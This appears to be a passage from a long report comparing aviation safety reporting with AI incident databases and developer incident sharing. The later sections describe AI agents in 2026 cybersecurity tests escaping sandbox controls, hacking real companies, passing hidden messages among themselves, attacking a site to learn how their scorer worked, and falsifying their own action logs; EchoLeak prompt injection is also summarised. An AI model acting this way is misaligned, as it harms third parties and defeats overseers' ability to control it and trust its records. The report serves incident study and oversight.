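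People who report to ASRS or CHIRP identify themselves briefly to a neutral body, and anyone can read the published results. Companies must do much more to take part in ASAP and ASIAS, and most of the findings are shared only with participants. The fullest data in aviation are therefore available mainly to organisations that contribute their own.

### Fixes that began with a report

NASA can cite specific corrections. In 2023 ASRS alerted Los Angeles airport to confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X on unused pavement and move it nearer the runway, so that crews would not mistake the area for a taxiway. Another alert that year concerned two charts showing aircraft circling in different directions at the same holding point. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and expected to have the charts corrected by October. Both faults were minor, but either could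 have contributed to an accident.

Connell reports that from 2007 to 2016 ASRS issued 2,100 alerts and received 887 replies. In a third of the replies, about 290, recipients said they had acted because of the alert or had started to. In another 15%, they said action had begun before the alert arrived. But they disputed the facts in 21% of replies, and in 13% they said the alert contained too little information to act on, which may be partly because identifying details had been removed. The recipients described their own actions, and nobody knows what happened after the alerts that drew no reply.

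NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. Many other people worked on these changes, so it is unclear how much the reports contributed. NASA acknowledges that no one can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

### What the reports cannot measure

Reporting is voluntary, and some people have more reason to report than others. Pilots often file to qualify for the waiver of penalties, according to *nasa asrs reports*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the reports and controllers sent 3%. The database therefore contains much more about what pilots notice and worry about than about what controllers and mechanics see.

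No one knows how many events go unreported. NASA says, for example, that it receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, and that these might be more than half of all cases or a small fraction. A place where pilots know about ASRS can look more dangerous than one where they don't. The reports also lack the exposure data needed to compare one airport with another.

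The FAA adds that nobody investigates most of the reports to check their accuracy. It advises against using them to determine trends and recommends them for identifying hazards that deserve further study. That limit is sensible, but a single good report may be enough to warn another operator.

The flight recordings and radar data in ASIAS avoid much of this difficulty because they cover both uneventful and alarming flights and do not depend on people being willing to report their own mistakes. Even so, the worst American air accident in more than 23 years happened at an airport where all of these systems were collecting data.

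### The collision near Reagan National

On the evening of 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and PSA Airlines Flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path down the east bank of the river. Airliners landing on runway 33 crossed this path at low altitude. The charted maximum altitude for helicopters was 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the shoreline would be only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent, and the gap was smaller further out over the water. The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airliners apart, and controllers relied heavily on helicopter pilots to see the airliners and avoid them. That night the helicopter's instructor pilot probably identified the wrong aircraft,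 and the crew's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low.

After the accident, the NTSB gathered the various systems' records of encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. Some events may appear in more than one row.

| Record | Period | Encounters | Who could see the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airlines (ASAP) | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 close calls | The airline concerned, ASIAS |
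| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 close calls | FAA, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 close calls | FAA, ASIAS |
| Public ASRS database | 1988 – 2024 | 33 close calls | Anyone |
| Commands from airliners' collision-avoidance equipment | 2021 – 2024 | 78 caused by helicopters | The airline concerned, ASIAS |
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 | FAA, ASIAS |
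| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 85 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |

The public database contained less than one close call a year, whereas radar recorded more than two a month in the closest category alone. Someone who could read only the public reports would have known that such encounters happened but badly underestimated how often. One of those reports, from April 2024, described a helicopter about 300 feet below an airliner about to land. The tower had not warned the crew, and the reporter asked for better separation from helicopters.

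Controllers in the airport's tower had recognised the danger years before. In 2013, after a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet, they formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, away from the approach to runway 33. Members recalled no formal response, though one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The group later proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one at the site of the 2025 collision. The FAA's charting office declined because it used "hotspot" only for hazards on the ground.

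The FAA's air traffic organisation held most of the data in the table but did not use them to look for this risk. Its national analyses combined all the traffic at each airport without examining local helicopters separately. Its software also flagged 874 risky encounters near the airport for human review between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken the rules, and they classified none of the encounters as a near midair collision. The FAA could not produce records of the annual route reviews that its own rules required.

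Comparison with other airports was falsely reassuring. Around Reagan National, collision-avoidance equipment issued commands to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7. But the equipment does not issue these commands below 900 feet during a descent, because they would often be false alarms, and the dangerous crossing was well below that height. ASIAS analysts had noticed some risk near two bridges further from the runway but could not see the same risk closer in. The equipment also gives a milder warning at lower altitudes, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record it.

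The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The 85 close calls that pilots reported were among 16,116 ASAP reports about the airport, and the 90 that controllers reported were among 172,518 mandatory reports. The investigators knew what to search for, and many of the radar encounters may have involved pilots who had each other in sight. But the difficulty of spotting the warnings does not explain why the FAA failed to act on the working group's proposals, because the controllers had identified the location before the accident.

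Some people in the tower may also have kept quiet. A former quality-control specialist told investigators that many losses of separation went unreported because managers thought reports made the tower look bad. She said she had faced retaliation for raising concerns. Other controllers said they felt comfortable reporting, and they had filed hundreds of voluntary reports. Even when a rule protects people from punishment for a report, they can face other pressure not to file one.

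PSA Airlines took part in ASIAS and reviewed its own pilots' reports, yet it had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters. It had no access to the FAA's radar counts of close encounters. The pilots' union did not know of the risk either. Investigators interviewed four PSA pilots based at the airport, two of whom had never heard of the helicopter routes.

The Army had the least information of anyone involved. It did not take part in ASIAS, ask the FAA for data or monitor its helicopters' flight recordings for safety. An Army official said that Pentagon policy required such monitoring but the money had never come. Army helicopter pilots generally believed that staying at or below 200 feet kept them clear of airliners landing on runway 33. FAA data later showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights along that stretch of Route 4 had exceeded the limit at least once. The Army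 was not concealing anything, and it could have asked for this information. Its case shows how an operator outside a pool can take a lack of reports to mean that there is no danger.

The NTSB's finding of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to review the route or act on recommendations. Poor data sharing appears later, among the contributing factors. This order seems right, because the FAA had the evidence and a proposed remedy. The FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025, about six weeks after the collision.

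Better sharing would have mattered more to the helicopter operators. When a helicopter without collision-avoidance equipment set off an alarm in an airliner, the helicopter pilot might never find out, and the FAA had no established process for telling the operator. One operator eventually learned that its helicopters had been causing these alarms, and it changed its procedures.

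## The public AI record: what incident databases contain

Nuclear utilities and airlines learn about failures elsewhere in their industries largely because the people and companies involved report them. The main public records of AI failures draw mostly on news coverage, so a company can appear in them without having reported anything. Anyone, including a covert operator, can read the entries. An entry usually describes who was harmed and roughly how, but it seldom has enough technical detail for an engineer to look for the same fault in another system.

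### How the databases find incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other public document, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. Editors decide whether a system is implicated by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They do not investigate whether every allegation is true.

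The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. One language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event is given their most common label. Another model writes a summary and checks whether the event is already in the monitor. Articles that appear more than four days after the event are likely to create a duplicate entry.

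The OECD does not verify the stories in its monitor. One entry concerns a claim that the model Claude Fable 5 had replaced most of a software development workforce. The monitor's automated explanation describes the claim as anonymous and unverified, but the monitor still classifies it as an incident because it describes job losses.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AIID's entries by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of incidents classified at 1,600. The tracker collects no reports of its own, so adding that figure to the AIID's total would count the same events twice.

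The databases also differ in what they count. Suppose a newspaper had reported everything in the invented hospital case. The patient's death in September would be an incident in both the AIID and the OECD monitor. The near miss in June would be an incident in the AIID, because an administrator stopped the agent by luck. The OECD would probably call it a hazard, its term for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The agent's deletion of old rotas in March would probably be too minor for the AIID, since the hospital restored them the same afternoon. The careless password in January would not qualify either.

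If the agent's own safeguards had stopped the deletion in June, AIID editors would usually have left the attempt out too. Yet a thief running the model without the developer's safeguards would especially want to know about attempts that those safeguards had stopped.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) criticised the public databases for leaving out near misses and vulnerabilities. The AIID's current definition covers near misses, but its editors still depend on somebody making them public. The hospital would have had little reason to announce what happened in June.

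### One entry, from court filing to record

In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case that contained legal errors generated by AI. Atherton and McGregor use the case as an example in their guide, so readers can follow how an editor would turn it into a record.

The editor first decides whether the event qualifies. An invented citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft is normally a product error, but it is an incident if the lawyer files it with a court. The editor then searches for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the editor adds a later article or court order about the filing to that record as another report, rather than creating a new incident. By March 2026 the AIID held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four each, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*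 (2026).

Next, the editor writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in the other fields. Under the guide's rules, the record would look roughly like this:

| Field | What the record would contain | What an engineer would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The filing date, apparently 9 April 2026 | When the errors entered the draft, and who read it afterwards |
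| Developer | Blank, or a broad class such as "generative AI developers" | Which company's model it was, and which version |
| System | Generative AI; AI-assisted legal drafting | The tool's instructions and settings, and whether it could search a legal database |
| Deployer | Sullivan & Cromwell; law firms | Which checks the firm required, and why they failed |
| Harmed parties | The parties to the case, and possibly the court | How many other filings the same tool had helped to draft, and how many had errors |
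| Description | What happened and how AI contributed | What the lawyer asked for, and what the tool returned |

Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess who developed an undisclosed tool, for example from a law firm's list of clients. This is good editorial practice, but the record then does not show whether the failure involved the same model, which is what someone with a stolen model would most need to know. An accident caused by a stolen model could also leave a record with neither the model nor the operator named.

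### What it would take to explain an incident

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators would need to know when an agent fails. Some causes lie in how the developer built the system, such as its training data or standing instructions. Others lie in the situation, such as a badly worded task or a malicious web page. The agent may also overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out an action incorrectly. To tell these causes apart, investigators need three kinds of information:

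- **Activity logs.** These record what went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including any reasoning the model wrote before acting.
- **System documentation and access.** Investigators need the exact model version, its settings and a history of recent changes. After a serious incident they may also need access to the model so that they can rerun the event.
- **Tool information.** This covers which tools the agent could use, what permissions it had, what the tools returned and any errors that occurred.

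In the hospital case, the tool records would show that the password gave the agent access to the prescription folders. The logs would show what task the agent was working on when it deleted the folders. The change history would show whether the company had updated the agent shortly before.

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that could read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it. The public advisories showed that Copilot's defences had missed both the malicious instructions and the outgoing data. But outsiders could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.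 This matters to other developers because the two faults may need different remedies.

Ezell and colleagues found that neither the AIID nor the OECD monitor collects these logs, system details and tool records. Nobody appears to have counted how many entries name the exact model version or its settings. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that media reports generally lack technical detail and that most AIID incidents have no public report by official investigators.

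The missing information may also be deleted. In 2025 Anthropic kept its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so the logs of an incident that took two months to reach the news could already be gone. Even with full access, a developer may struggle to find the cause. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, might have combined to cause the problem.

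### What the entries are about, and how reliably people classify them

Much of the public record concerns people using AI to cause harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all incidents, and that the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. An earlier version of the tracker classified 51% of incidents as intentional and only 2% as having occurred before a system's release. An engineer worried that an agent might delete records can learn little from a scam that used a celebrity's face, because the software in the scam did what its user wanted.

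The causes of the remaining incidents are difficult to classify. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents from three databases, all involving children. The coders' agreement about how each system had failed was only 0.67, where 1 would be perfect, which is below the usual threshold for firm conclusions. The coders also recorded only one main failure per incident. This leaves out earlier failures, such as the hospital's carelessness with a password, which are often the ones another operator could still correct.

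The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of how well language models classify incidents. Two experts and eight models read reports on the same 10 incidents and classified each incident by severity of harm, cause, broad risk type, narrower risk type, and risk level under the EU's AI Act. The experts worked separately, then agreed on final answers, which the researchers used to score the models.

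The experts often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the EU risk level. Several models did at least as well as this human baseline on severity, cause and broad type of risk. But on the EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the experts' final answers less often than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five classifications.

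This is encouraging for a project that has to process thousands of reports, but it is weak evidence that the classifications are correct. With 10 incidents, changing one answer can shift a score by 10 percentage points. The researchers also tested the revised instructions on the same incidents they had used to write them. They compared the models with the experts' agreed answers but compared the experts only with each other. This probably favoured the models, because discussion would have removed some of the experts' individual mistakes. Even a better classifier could not supply a cause that the original news story left out.

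### Why a rising count is not a failure rate

The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly total had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD monitor records many more, with a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. The OECD reported a total of about 17,629 incidents and hazards by mid-September.

The AIID has continued to grow. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 108 new entries in the three months to January 2026, and a later roundup by Atherton reports 148 from May to July. Some new entries cover older events, such as the Croatian deepfakes from 2023 and 2024 added in early 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026), so the totals for past years keep changing. This backfilling probably does not explain the rise from 2024 to 2025, because editors have had less time to find events from 2025.

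Growing interest in AI stories could explain part of it. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they seem to get more media attention. The AIID's totals also depend heavily on seven submitters, who had supplied more than 70% of its incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). One of them could noticeably change a year's total by working more or fewer hours.

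A survey of companies by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey gives a less dramatic picture. The share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

The larger problem is exposure, meaning how much people use AI. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count combines exposure with how readily people report harm and how often each use causes harm, and only the last of these is a failure rate.

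They illustrate the difference with conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times as many |
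| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

By these estimates, each conversation had become safer, although the total number of harmful ones had grown. Someone who looked only at the AIID might conclude that chatbots had become six times as dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues estimate only about a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell while use grew.

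Mengesha and colleagues based their estimates largely on OpenAI's figures for how many users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond badly, which they applied to every chatbot. They multiplied the number of relevant conversations by OpenAI's share of bad responses to estimate the number of harmful conversations, so the fall in the harmful share comes entirely from the company's own measurements. The AIID entries supplied examples and a minimum, but had almost no effect on the result.

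The method also fails for some of the most common kinds of entry. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in deepfake scams or cyberattacks, because attackers do not disclose how often they try, and failed attempts usually go unreported.

Comparing companies by their incident counts is no more reliable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet. Both companies have enormous numbers of users and are covered closely by the media. A covert operator could have a much higher failure rate and appear in no entries.

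### Why companies did not contribute

Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, had hoped it would become part of a federation in which companies and governments collected and shared their own incident data. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), published in June, he concludes that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped.

McGregor blames liability law. A plaintiff must establish harm to win damages, and an incident record is by definition an account of harm. If a company writes down honestly what went wrong and why, a court may later order it to give that record to the people suing it. This risk has grown as courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor observes that many companies collect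 complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information but do not describe it as harm.

The explanation is plausible, though McGregor offers no direct evidence of how companies made their decisions. Fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators could have the same effect. Airlines and nuclear utilities give his account some support, since they can also face lawsuits but share candid reports under legal protection from disclosure. AI companies might share more if they had similar protection.

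McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems. Governments have coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities for decades, and people generally accept that this helps both companies and the public. Collecting evidence of harm would meet more political resistance because it could increase powerful companies' liabilities. Starting with security is probably the most achievable option, but at first it would leave out failures without an attacker, such as the deletion of the hospital's records.

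He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This could make a company's own products safer, but other operators would learn nothing unless the company shared the results.

The public databases have been useful even without the companies' data. The Guardian used the AIID's analysis in its reporting on deepfake fraud, and the OECD based its common framework for reporting incidents partly on the AIID's work. The MIT tracker's results have appeared in the *World Disasters Report* and *Time*. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes linking past incidents to current uses of AI where the same risk remains. McGregor says the AIID's work has enabled thousands of people to build better and safer systems, but gives no examples of the faults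 they fixed.

Most of these uses depend on knowing what kinds of harm occur, which a news story can often show. Engineers have learned more in a few technical fields where the reports contain enough detail. *From Incidents to Insights* cites a 2022 study of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. The researchers could draw broad lessons about the causes because official transport investigators had published their findings.

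## How AI developers tell one another and governments about failures

AI developers contribute little to the public databases, partly because they fear lawsuits. But six have agreed to share safety information privately, and new laws require developers to report the worst incidents to governments. These arrangements were tested in 2026, when AI agents in cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into the systems of real companies. At least one developer searched its own records because another had publicly disclosed an incident. As far as outsiders can tell, neither the private agreement nor the reporting laws prompted that search.

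### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Rivals that exchange information risk breaking competition law and giving away trade secrets, so the Forum spent about a year settling the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had already tried a simpler approach, for example by alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several ways around a model's safeguards.

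The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. One example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or tamper with it. Members can share who the attackers might be and what signs they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

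The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine purposes for which a member company may use the information it receives, including testing models, improving safeguards, detecting misuse and preparing for incidents. A member that learns of a jailbreak from a rival can train its own model to resist it, but may not use the rival's information to build a more capable product.

This scope covers some failures more clearly than others. If the agent in the invented hospital case had deleted prescription records because an attacker had hidden an instruction in a file, the flaw would clearly qualify. If the agent had misunderstood its task, the failure might seem too minor, because the Forum limits sharing to serious risks to national security and public safety. INPO, by contrast, kept even insignificant reports so that it could look for patterns.

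The Frontier Model Forum's progress update on the first year, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the shared information to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. According to the May brief, the sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

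The only evidence that the agreement works currently comes from the Forum, which runs it, and outsiders cannot check it. Neither document gives the number of items shared, names the companies that contributed them or describes a fault that a member fixed as a result. The Forum has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but it could publish a count of the items shared without helping attackers. NASA publishes such a count for its aviation reports.

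### What the law requires

Members decide what to tell the Forum. The law gives developers less choice, but it covers only very serious events.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same list as California's | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
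| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable authority, such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
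| Whether other developers see it | Only anonymised totals, in a yearly summary from 2027 | Only what the office puts in its annual report | Not routinely, since authorities must protect confidential information |

Other developers learn little from these reports. An engineer might learn from a yearly total that three developers had lost control of a model, but not what to look for in another model. AI developers have no arrangement like the one among American nuclear utilities, which mailed INPO copies of the reports they had to file with the regulator, so that the reports required by law also reached the sharing network.

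In California, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The EU's voluntary code treats the theft itself as a serious security breach, which a developer should report within five days. Most of the large American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined. California's reporting duties apply to the company that trained the model, so a thief who only runs a stolen copy has no duty to report under that law.

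The United States has been slower to act at the federal level. In an August 2026 letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) was still calling for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations, and argued that the country could not wait for a more consequential incident. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to warn operators of critical infrastructure about AI security threats. Such a centre would help with attacks but would probably receive few reports of failures that involve no attacker.

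### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face, a victim, gave the first public sign of the 2026 incidents in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July. On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI led its staff to unusual activity by agents taking a cybersecurity test. On 20 July they connected this activity to the attack on Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The agents had got around controls meant to keep them off the internet.

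Anthropic began searching its records two days after that announcement, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. They stopped all cybersecurity tests on the first day, and by the second they had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

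On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular, the contractor whose tests the models had been taking, about the intrusions and tried to reach the three organisations affected. The two it reached had noticed nothing, so those intrusions might never have come to light without the search. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

| Intrusions | When they happened | When the developer found out | What led to the discovery | When the public found out |
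|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | July | 19–20 July | A security alert | 21 July |
| Three by Anthropic's models | From April | 23–24 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| A fourth by an Anthropic model | January | August | Preparing records for outside investigators | September |
| Three by Google's model | May | End of July | Someone informed Google | September |

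Irregular also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google. On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's models. Google learned at the end of July that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an Irregular test in May. The timing suggests that Anthropic's search led Irregular to check its work for other clients, although it may have had other reasons.

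The companies differed in how much they told the public. OpenAI acknowledged the Irregular incident on 4 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement brief and vague, though a spokesperson promised Fortune (2026) a full retrospective. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google's case became public only in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had not thought public disclosure necessary.

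Google may have been right about its legal duty, since California's law did not require OpenAI to report even the larger attack on Hugging Face. Nobody died or was injured, and the reporting requirement most likely to apply was the one for models that deceive their developer. It applies only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. These failures were serious and had useful lessons for every other developer, but whether they were published depended largely on each company's choice.

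The UK government's AI Security Institute was more forthcoming. On 4 August it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests, for which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. According to CyberScoop, the institute accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but said it had not anticipated how severe the behaviour would be. The institute could publish this account because it had run the test and held the records, unlike a regulator that only receives reports.

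### One contractor, several developers

A warning about the faulty tests would have been useful to developers for months. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January. Its other three came in April or later, and Google's three came in May. Irregular built all the Anthropic tests and ran the Google test. If anyone had noticed the January intrusion at the time and told Irregular's other clients, those clients could have checked their tests for an open internet connection before using them.

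The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* quotes an Irregular spokesperson who called the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The three developers had the same fault in a test that Irregular supplied, much as Babcock & Wilcox's customers had the same misleading instrument. In early August, Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected. Google had by then known about its own case for about a week.

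Irregular's customers could at least receive a private warning. They also had a reason to tell Irregular what they found, since Irregular could then correct the tests for everyone. A thief could not safely hire such a contractor to test a stolen model. The thief would therefore avoid this fault, but would get no warning if a similar one affected tests it had copied or built.

All four developers belonged to the Forum, whose agreement covers both cyberattack abilities and model autonomy. Neither OpenAI's announcement of 21 July nor Anthropic's of 30 July mentions the Forum, though members may have exchanged details through it that they cannot discuss. But Anthropic began its search in response to public information on OpenAI's website, so a covert operator could have begun one the same day.

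### The signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had seen part of the problem two months earlier, in training runs in May. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, and some found ways onto the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one internal team noticed both behaviours late that month.

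On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the software store offline. The security team removed exposed passwords and later rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. Tests resumed, and by 8 July agents had found a new way to leave messages. The managers leading the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault in one piece of software, so they fixed that fault and restarted the agents that had caused the outage.

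Babcock & Wilcox made a similar mistake after Davis-Besse, when it focused on why the valve had stuck and overlooked what the crew did next. In both companies somebody noticed the more important problem, but the people who could act on it did not understand it, and a sharing network cannot pass on a warning that its member has not recognised.

A small covert operator might do better here, because the person who notices something odd could also be the one who decides what to do. But it would have fewer people watching. OpenAI has a security team and automatic alerts, and its agents still spent about a week breaking into systems before an alert exposed them.

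OpenAI could have told other developers about the May observations even without fully understanding them. There is no public record of whether it did so through the Forum, which recommends sharing such early signs. If it did, the information did not lead Anthropic to search its test records before late July.

### What investigators found in the logs

Most of this history comes from the companies responsible for the failures. The main exception is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's full account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent one another.

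About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody could have counted them from outside, because Hugging Face saw only what reached its own systems.

In its first announcement, in July, OpenAI said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found from the logs that the models had already worked out how to produce the right answers. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Another developer that relied on OpenAI's announcement might have decided to hide its test answers more carefully, which would not have addressed this motive.

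The tests were part of the cause. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some tasks were probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Other developers can act on this finding by checking whether their own tests contain impossible tasks and by giving agents an acceptable way to stop.

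METR also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. They succeeded in parts of about 7% of the records METR examined, though only in small and obvious trials. Investigators of a future incident, and operators that rely on an agent's logs to supervise it, may therefore be unable to assume that those logs are accurate.

More data improved the investigation considerably. On their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They thought a name that appeared throughout the messages referred to a stage of a joint project. On the third visit, they had a much larger set and learned that the name belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work. Someone who had read only a published summary could not have discovered such a mistake.

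OpenAI limited what the researchers could examine and publish. It chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out most of the early activity in May and June and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR could not run the main model involved. The agreed questions did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR could describe the terms of the investigation. METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

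METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had misled the researchers. METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern had affected some of its wording. Even so, its findings are much stronger evidence than a company's account alone, because the researchers could read the original records and ask nine OpenAI researchers about them.

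METR has argued that investigators should trace misbehaviour back to the training that produced it, which could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to allowing this. It gives METR at least eight weeks, wide access to records from before and after the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees.

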